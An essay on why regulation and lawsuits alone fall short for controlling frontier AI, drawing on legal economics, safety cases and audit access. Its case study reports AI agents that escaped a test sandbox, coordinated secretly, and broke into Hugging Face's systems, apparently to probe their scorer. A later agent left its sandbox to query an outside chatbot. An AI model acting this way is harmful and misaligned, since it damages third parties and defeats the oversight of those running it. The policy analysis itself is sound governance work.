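# The limits of regulation and lawsuits as means of controlling harmful AI systems

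## Regulation and lawsuits as ways of controlling AI

Regulation and liability are the two main legal means of controlling a dangerous technology. Regulation operates mostly before any harm occurs. A legislature or government agency sets rules on how companies may build, test or sell a product, and officials can punish a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies after the harm. A victim sues, a court decides who was responsible, and the responsible party pays damages. The damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent accidents.

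Lawyers often call regulation *ex ante* (before the event) and liability *ex post* (after it), but there are exceptions. An agency can fine a company after an accident, and a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, while the harm is still only a threat. Liability also varies in strictness. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the injurer took too little care, whereas under strict liability the injurer has to pay however careful it was.

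AI law is young. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, identifies the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, as perhaps the earliest example. It required organisations that make automated decisions, such as those about credit, to explain some of the logic to the people concerned. The EU proposed a general AI Act in 2021, then had to revise it heavily at the last minute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025. Plaintiffs have also sued over the use of copyrighted works in training and over the suicides of young people.

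### The substance of rules and the machinery behind them

Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks most of this activity has concentrated on substance, the limits that governments want to place on AI. She separates substance from legal infrastructure, which is the rules, institutions and processes a state uses to produce its substantive rules and put them into effect. A speed limit, for example, is substance, but it would be hard to enforce without infrastructure such as the registration system that lets police connect a number plate to an owner.

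In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before deploying such a model in a country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data went into it, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard or run any particular test. They set the starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, and they did not claim that danger began there.

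Substantive regulation, unlike a registry, sets what an AI system or its developer must achieve or must not do. A government can have a good registry without any substantive regulation. Hadfield would also require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, so that officials could halt its deployment by suspending the registration. Officials would still need a standard for deciding when to do that, and most of the difficulties peculiar to AI lie in writing that standard and checking whether it is met.

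### Four conditions for choosing between the two means

The classic account of when to rely on regulation and when on liability is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. He treats both as ways to reduce the risk of accidents and names four conditions that determine which works better.

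The choice between regulation and lawsuits depends partly on who best understands both the danger of an activity and the cost of precautions. Often that is the company. Liability then has the advantage, because it lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay for choosing badly, whereas an official who knows less will tend to demand too much care or too little. Regulation has the advantage when understanding the danger takes research that no single firm would pay for, as with a chemical whose effects appear only after decades.

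The deterrent effect of lawsuits also depends on whether the injurer can pay. Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The precaution would prevent $50 million of damage on average, so it is well worth taking. But a company worth only $500 million cannot lose more than that, so the precaution would save the company only $5 million on average, and it would do better financially to skip it.

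Victims may also not sue, because each may have lost too little, the harm may surface years later, or they may be unable to tell who caused it. This has the same effect on the company's calculation. If the company in the example could pay in full but expected victims to sue successfully only one time in ten, its average saving would again be $5 million. In general, suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of an accident by *p*, the accident would do harm *H*, and the company has assets *A* and faces a probability *q* of having to pay. Society gains from the precaution when *c* is less than *pH*. Even under strict liability, the company gains only when *c* is less than *pq* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Regulation closes this gap by requiring the precaution.

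The last condition is administrative cost. Lawsuits are expensive, but they cost money only when something has gone wrong and somebody sues. A regulator costs money every year, and even careful companies have to fill in its forms.

Shavell concluded that societies' actual choices between liability and regulation are broadly sensible. Liability mainly governs ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. Frontier AI fits this scheme badly. Developers usually know far more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. But the harms that worry people most could exceed any company's assets, be spread over millions of victims, or be hard to trace to their cause, and each of these favours regulation. Regulators are therefore likely to know too little, and the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to deter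 a company. Developers also have an incomplete understanding of their own models, a complication Shavell had no reason to consider in 1983.

### Models, weights and agents

Developers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as programmers do with conventional software. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers start with a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units when the network makes mistakes. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a leading model has billions of weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer rewards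 outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can yet tell from them what the model will do in a new situation.

Hadfield contrasts AI models with an aircraft's autopilot, a very complicated program whose failures engineers can trace to code that a human wrote. AI models can behave in surprising ways that are hard to explain even afterwards. When researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code, it learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began advising users with marital troubles to hire a hitman.

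An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers build agents, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, by adding software called scaffolding that lets a model plan and act. With an ordinary chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Agents matter legally because they remove this safeguard, since an agent may send a message or run a program before anyone checks it.

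### What "insufficient on their own" means

Doubts about controlling AI through regulation and lawsuits predate today's models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), written when driverless cars were the leading example, separates the difficulties that arise before harm from those that arise after it. Regulating AI before it causes harm would be difficult because people could develop it discreetly, with little physical infrastructure, and contributors could be scattered across many places. The danger might also emerge only when separately designed components were combined, and outsiders might be unable to detect harmful features. Holding people liable after harm would be difficult because an autonomous system can do things its makers did not foresee and can slip out of the control of those legally responsible for it.

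Part of this list is out of date, though the worry about opacity has held up much better. Bengio and colleagues put the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and such work is hard to do discreetly in a garage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the problem of scattered actors returns.

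Scherer still thought regulation should be possible, partly because large corporations were taking over AI development and the law has long experience of dealing with them. He proposed combining regulation with lawsuits. An agency would certify AI systems, and makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn’t Law*, likewise hold that nobody can directly audit deep-learning systems against regulations, but that governments should not abandon the expert agency entirely. Hadfield goes somewhat further and denies that "normal legal methods" will be enough for AI that transforms the economy, but she proposes more law of a different kind.

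The claim is therefore only that regulation and lawsuits are insufficient on their own. That is, even with sensible substantive rules and courts open to victims, some serious harms from advanced AI would still get through unless somebody also supplied things that a statute or a judgment cannot create, such as a reliable way of telling what a model will do. Regulation and lawsuits are not useless, since even one developer adding a safeguard because it fears a fine shows that they change something.

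Regulation and lawsuits can make up for each other's faults, so a list of those faults does not establish even the limited claim. An agency can require insurance from a company too poor to pay damages, and a lawsuit can uncover documents that the agency never saw. The combination is weak where both have the same fault, or where separate faults affect the same case. For example, if an agency cannot determine whether a model is safe, a court may also struggle to determine whether its developer took enough care.

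Whether regulation and lawsuits are adequate also depends on how severe the harms could be. Hadfield points out that three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about this. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments to act immediately against risks to human existence, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous and expects regulation to stifle innovation needlessly. If LeCun is right, the law can treat AI much as it treats cars, preventing many accidents and compensating for others, and it can succeed without preventing every accident. But if Bengio and Hinton are right, even one failure could be too many, and there might be no survivors to compensate. Governments have to choose before the disagreement is settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may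 leave society exposed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased research prototype, could break into software. It had disabled certain safeguards to measure their full ability and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped through a flaw in an internal service on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside evaluators to whom OpenAI gave access, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the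 agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network. They connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced odd network activity to agents in a test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service. They made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

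The account of who knew what, and when, comes largely from OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine how the company detected or handled the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important without a note in the text. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit over the incident, alleges instead that OpenAI learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

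On either version, three of Shavell's conditions cause problems here. The knowledge was inside OpenAI, where an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission as early as May. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it could hardly sue before it knew who the attacker was. It might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own, since its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Working out what the agents had done was also expensive. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, but still had to leave much of the work of reading the transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A court or an agency would have to examine the same transcripts,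 probably with less help from the company.

For lawsuits, only OpenAI's ability to pay looks unproblematic. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and a company of OpenAI's size can cover that loss. Regulation that takes effect when a developer puts a model on the market would not have applied to the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

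## Writing safety rules for systems that have no specification

Safety regulators usually identify a hazard, write a measurable requirement to address it, and then check a design against that requirement. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the tubes heat up, react with steam and become brittle, and may then shatter and release radioactive material. In 1974 American regulators required that, after a pipe break, the hottest part of the tubing not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and that oxidation consume no more than 17% of the tubing's thickness at any point.

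A company that wanted a licence had to calculate the peak temperature for breaks of various sizes and locations, using a computer model it had compared with experiments. Officials could check the calculation because the design documents gave the thickness of the tubes and the capacity of the emergency pumps, and the physics of heat and steam linked those figures to a temperature. If the builder departed from the drawings, an inspector could measure by how much.

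### Why the method fails for a trained model

Judge and colleagues argue that regulators have nothing like this to work from for deep-learning systems, because no engineer designed the systems' behaviour. Their paper's title plays on "code is law", the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase for how software determines what its users can and cannot do. An inspector cannot look for the line of a neural network's code that permits a forbidden action, because the code mostly multiplies inputs by weights and looks much the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one.

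Suppose a legislature wanted to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The hazard is clear, and the requirement is easy to write: an agent must not enter a computer system without the owner's permission. Checking compliance is hard because no design document shows what the agent will do if somebody gives it an impossible task and a poorly secured network, and an inspector cannot work it out from the weights. The inspector can test the model in various situations, but those will be a small sample of the situations it later encounters.

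Developers write documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Unlike a reactor drawing, which describes what the builders will make, to within a known tolerance, the Model Spec describes what OpenAI hopes training will produce. A regulator could order a company to follow its own specification but would have no way to confirm that the model conformed to it.

The problem is less severe for narrow systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a system built for one task can be judged by how well it does that task. If a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will repay, evaluators can compare its predictions with loans whose outcomes are known. A general-purpose model has no single task to test it on. Lawmakers sometimes overlook this difference. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defines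 AI broadly enough to include chatbots but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, a requirement that makes sense for a credit score but very little sense for a poem.

Lawmakers have therefore tended to regulate what they can observe more easily than a model's future behaviour: the computing power used in training, the developer's own safety plan, the care the developer took and the harm that resulted.

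### Training compute as a proxy

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European threshold but below California's, which is 10^26.

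A developer whose model crosses the European threshold has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mostly have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can argue that its model should be an exception even though it crosses the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

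Wang and colleagues accept that compute is easy to define and measure but consider it a poor proxy for many of the harms people worry about. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and better tools can make an existing model more dangerous with no further training. Compute works tolerably for choosing which developers to examine, since the most capable models have generally needed the most of it, but officials cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is safe.

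Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects than models, because using a model to write a children's story carries different risks from using it to give legal advice. This approach would work for many everyday harms, but it would have done little about the damage at Hugging Face, which occurred before anyone had used the prototype commercially.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and better models score lower. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity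 of 4. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports, and would make a model's passing the first threshold depend on people still being able to monitor it.

Perplexity would show when a model gained more ability from the same compute. But the score depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so regulators would have to standardize both. Perplexity is also just another measure of ability, and two equally able models may differ greatly in how likely they are to break into a server.

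The prototype in the Hugging Face incident could have crossed any of these thresholds without being subject to the European duties, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is easier to bring within the Act because it is a commercial model. But even for that model, the duty to assess and reduce risk does not specify how securely a developer must isolate a cyber test.

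### A duty to follow one's own plan

California's SB 53 leaves more of the rule-writing to the developer. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a company that trains a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

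The law built on a voluntary practice that began in September 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a company committing to delay development or deployment of a model that has capability X until safeguards Y are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way of getting that help. Officials still have no specification of the model, but the commitment specifies how the company should act, so they can compare what it did with what it promised.

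The obvious weakness is that the company chooses what to promise. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), which concentrates on the first version of Anthropic's framework, Kasirzadeh criticises developers for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also found too little to hold a developer accountable if it wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe. Making such plans binding may even penalise candour, because a company with a detailed plan has more promises to break than one with a vague plan.

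The plans also concentrate on extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The losses at Hugging Face were far below both thresholds. An official could still treat the attack as evidence of a catastrophic risk, but would have to argue from what happened that the harm could have been far greater.

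SB 53 comes closer to covering the incident than the EU Act does, because the plan it requires must cover internal use. But SB 53's separate transparency report would not have been due, since a developer owes it only when it makes a model available to third parties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan under both laws, applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally", for risks from circumventing oversight. Lawyers could dispute whether a prototype in a sandbox has been deployed at all.

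Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded much of this in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that the industry's earlier frameworks mainly covered deploying finished models and dealt less with developing them. A company could have followed such a framework and still run the July test. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the legislators behind SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois also asked the leading companies in September to negotiate a further agreement, with outside verification, to supplement legislation.

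### Reasonable care and forbidden outcomes

A legislature can avoid technical detail by requiring reasonable care. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care". Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A standard like this does not go out of date when developers invent a new training method.

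Colorado's clause would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which had nothing to do with discrimination. California's general duty could cover it, because it has no exemption for internal testing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition rather than negligence, but foreseeability is also central to whether someone took reasonable care.

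CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Courts consider industry custom, but they don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs had radios, but they were available. By the same reasoning, a court could fault OpenAI for leaving a test network connected to the internet, since engineers know how to disconnect one. It would have more trouble faulting a company for failing to give its model reliable intentions, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

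The standard also gives engineers little guidance in advance. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes a bill under negotiation in the US Senate in September 2026 that would require developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. The newsletter objects that neither the bill nor the audits and testing standards proposed alongside it cover how a company should build a sandbox or run a dangerous test, which is where the July failure occurred.

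Lawmakers can also forbid a result and leave the developer to work out how to avoid it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if distorting decisions was not the system's objective, so officials do not have to examine the model's internals or prove what the developer intended. But a developer cannot be sure of complying if it cannot predict how its model will behave, and officials may learn of a violation only from the victims.

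The relevant American ban on break-ins is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended them to. Congress could make developers liable for any break-in by their agents, regardless of intent. That would clearly cover the incident, including the prototype. But the law would still apply only after a break-in, and it would prevent the next one only if the penalty changed how developers ran their tests.

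### Rules that do not match the harm

A rule may do little about the problem that prompted it, even if a government can write and enforce it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They considered whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether a government has the staff and organisation to apply them. They found technical and institutional obstacles to every proposal, as well as possible side effects.

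| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need expertise to choose and verify it | Heavy burdens on some companies for little benefit |
| Registration | Criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of models, evasion, overlapping agencies | Less independent evaluation |
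| Licensing | Standards are hard to define for every application at once | Supervision and enforcement | Less competition, to the advantage of established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Keeping auditors independent | High cost |

Some rules depend on technology that doesn't exist. Several governments have considered requiring watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but experts dispute whether anyone can watermark text reliably. Guha and colleagues found no American agency with the position or resources to conduct audits. States have since begun to address this lack of institutions, though auditors will still need criteria to audit against. Illinois passed a law requiring third-party safety auditors in 2026, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that California enacted two laws in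 September establishing a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

Guha and colleagues use the term "regulatory mismatch" for a regulation's failure to address the harm it targets. Their main example is biological weapons. In 2023, MIT students with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour to identify possible pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them, which encouraged calls to restrict large language models. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They also worried that restrictions would push malicious users towards smaller, private models that officials could not see, while leaving gaps in the oversight of laboratories and suppliers. The Wikipedia comparison concerns 2023 models, so it is weak evidence about today's. The concern about laboratories and suppliers applies however capable the models are, because an attacker needs materials as well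 as advice.

They still support some regulation, including reporting of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, but they advise against creating a new "super-agency" for AI. Judge and colleagues, by contrast, want consolidated authority, licences and the capacity to intervene quickly. The two groups disagree partly about the kind of harm involved. A single agency makes more sense if the main danger is the model itself, wherever people use it, than if the dangers come from its use in lending, hiring and medicine, which existing agencies already supervise.

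### The comparison with medicines

The best reply to Judge and colleagues' pessimism about checking AI systems is that regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands. Scientists still debate how lithium steadies a patient's mood, though doctors have prescribed it for decades. American law requires a drug's manufacturer to supply evidence of safety and, since 1962, "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, but it does not require the Food and Drug Administration to work out the drug's mechanism.

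The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, could withhold approval without proving that the drug was dangerous. She thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and the drug was still off the American market when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects.

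Under a licensing system for AI, a developer would need official permission to take a step such as releasing a model, and would have to show that the step was safe enough. The regulator would not need a specification of the model's internal workings, and would reject the application if nobody could tell whether the model was safe.

However, the drug regulator can rely on evidence that AI developers mostly lack. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial and that each patient's reaction is independent of the others'. An AI agent may meet tools and tasks that no tester tried, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Agents' failures may also be linked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging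 messages, so counting each as a separate trial would have been misleading.

A capable AI agent can also harm outsiders earlier in its development than a new drug can, while its developer is still training or testing it. A new compound in a test tube poses little danger to people outside the laboratory, and manufacturers need separate clearance before they give it to human volunteers. A licence that applied only to release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, so the equivalent of a drug licence for frontier AI would have to apply before a risky training run or test.

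### Safety cases for training runs

Licensing settles who has to prove safety and when. A safety case is one form the proof could take. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, and traces the idea to industries where failures can kill. The writer of a safety case divides a claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which part of the argument is weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that a developer might have to justify training a model as well as releasing it.

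A safety case for OpenAI's July test might have given three reasons why the agents would not harm outsiders: they could not reach the internet, staff would stop them if they did, and the models were disinclined to attack. The third reason was doubtful from the start because OpenAI had deliberately weakened some safeguards. The second would have become doubtful after the alert of 27 June, when staff advised that the test could continue. A written safety case would have shown a reviewer how much depended on the network having no flaws, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaw.

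OpenAI has since adopted the idea. In August, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until it had more evidence of alignment and had validated its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model's successful actions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

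An inspector could check much of what is in the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists repeated attacks on the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limits on how far models may recognise that they are being tested. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. But by November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review between each stage, from research to internal use to release.

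OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, and therefore depends heavily on containment during research. The company now favours training frontier models with no live internet access. This is encouraging for regulators, because a computer network, unlike a model, has a specification. A law could require developers to disconnect models from the internet during training, and an inspector could examine the network much as a nuclear inspector examines a pump.

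But experience since July suggests that such a rule would need constant testing, because an AI system, unlike ordinary machinery, may look for ways around it. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and queried an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

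For a regulator to rely on safety cases for training, developers would need at least three further kinds of evidence, one of which concerns a model that does not yet exist. A reactor's safety case describes a finished design, but training changes the model, so test results from the start of training may not apply at the end. A developer would have to test the model at intervals and show that, in earlier runs, its forecasts of dangerous abilities were accurate and problems appeared early enough for staff to stop training.

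Developers would also need to show that the remaining risk is below an agreed limit. American guidance for airliners treats a catastrophic failure as improbable enough if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that estimate with failure rates for individual parts. There is no comparable agreed limit for an AI agent escaping control, and nobody has the records to estimate how likely that is.

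Safety cases also need review by people with no stake in the answer. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case and each has a veto. These managers, who include research leaders and the chief scientist, all work for the company that wants the model. An example of the danger is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's guidelines, if fully implemented, would be "miles ahead" of current practice, though he did not know whether they would be enough.

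Judge and colleagues hope eventually to do without much of this indirect evidence. They want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into systems that engineers can prove safe by formal verification. This method proves mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule. Engineers already use it for some chips and small, critical programs, but nobody has done so for the behaviour of a frontier model in the open world. They would first have to define what to rule out, such as "unauthorised access", precisely enough for a computer to check.

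## Testing and inspecting opaque models

Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a frontier model is safe, so inspectors have to test it and examine whatever they can. How much they learn depends partly on the access the developer gives them.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for an inspector's level of access come from security testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. An inspector with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector see the model's weights and its internal activity as it works on an input, and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability that the model gave each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access covers records instead of the model itself: training data, source code,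 internal test results and details of how the company uses the model.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether an agent will break into other people's computers. With black-box access, she can give it tasks on a mock network and watch what it does. She can also try to provoke a break-in, but she has to guess which situations might cause one, and there are far too many to test them all.

White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, because she can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back, since developers often suppress such abilities without removing them.

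Some facts are only in a company's records. An inspector could not have learned from any test that OpenAI's staff received an alert about network activity on 27 June 2026, or that somebody had given many agents impossible tasks by mistake. The inspector would have needed the company's logs and the test files.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of leading models relied on black-box access and some summary documents. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

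Some working auditors were less troubled. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company does black-box audits, wrote in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) that the paper was what happens when academics write about work that mostly goes on outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum but credits it with real advantages, because the auditor examines the actual system instead of the developer's description of it and sees how it would behave in practice. That is a good argument for a credit-scoring model, which handles a test application like any other, but a weaker one for an agent that may recognise a test and behave differently.

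An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, suggests that the two sides were partly talking about different audits. They trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) with varying gaps between their average predictions for two groups of people. They then trained other small networks, called probes, to estimate each gap as an auditor would. Giving the auditor more queries and more computing power usually reduced the error more than giving it access to the classifier's internals. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, which an auditor can see without that access.

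Access to the model's internals mattered far more in the second experiment, where the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer. The developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. Probes given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made, but they improved as Goyal and colleagues revealed more of the internals. The classifiers took only five input features, so the exact figures are a poor guide to frontier models, but the reasons for the results should still apply. An inspector checking whether a model discriminates in lending may be able to rely on many queries, while one checking whether the developer's evidence is genuine probably needs access to the internals.

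### What evaluators could examine in 2026

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier models still had limited access to them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often had black-box access and only days to finish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

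The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, each with a corresponding amount of information about the model. On their reading, black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, but a decision that depends on the test results might need white-box access.

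Access improved during the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. After the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators could read transcripts on OpenAI's premises. But Goyal and colleagues note that the inquiry covered only seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

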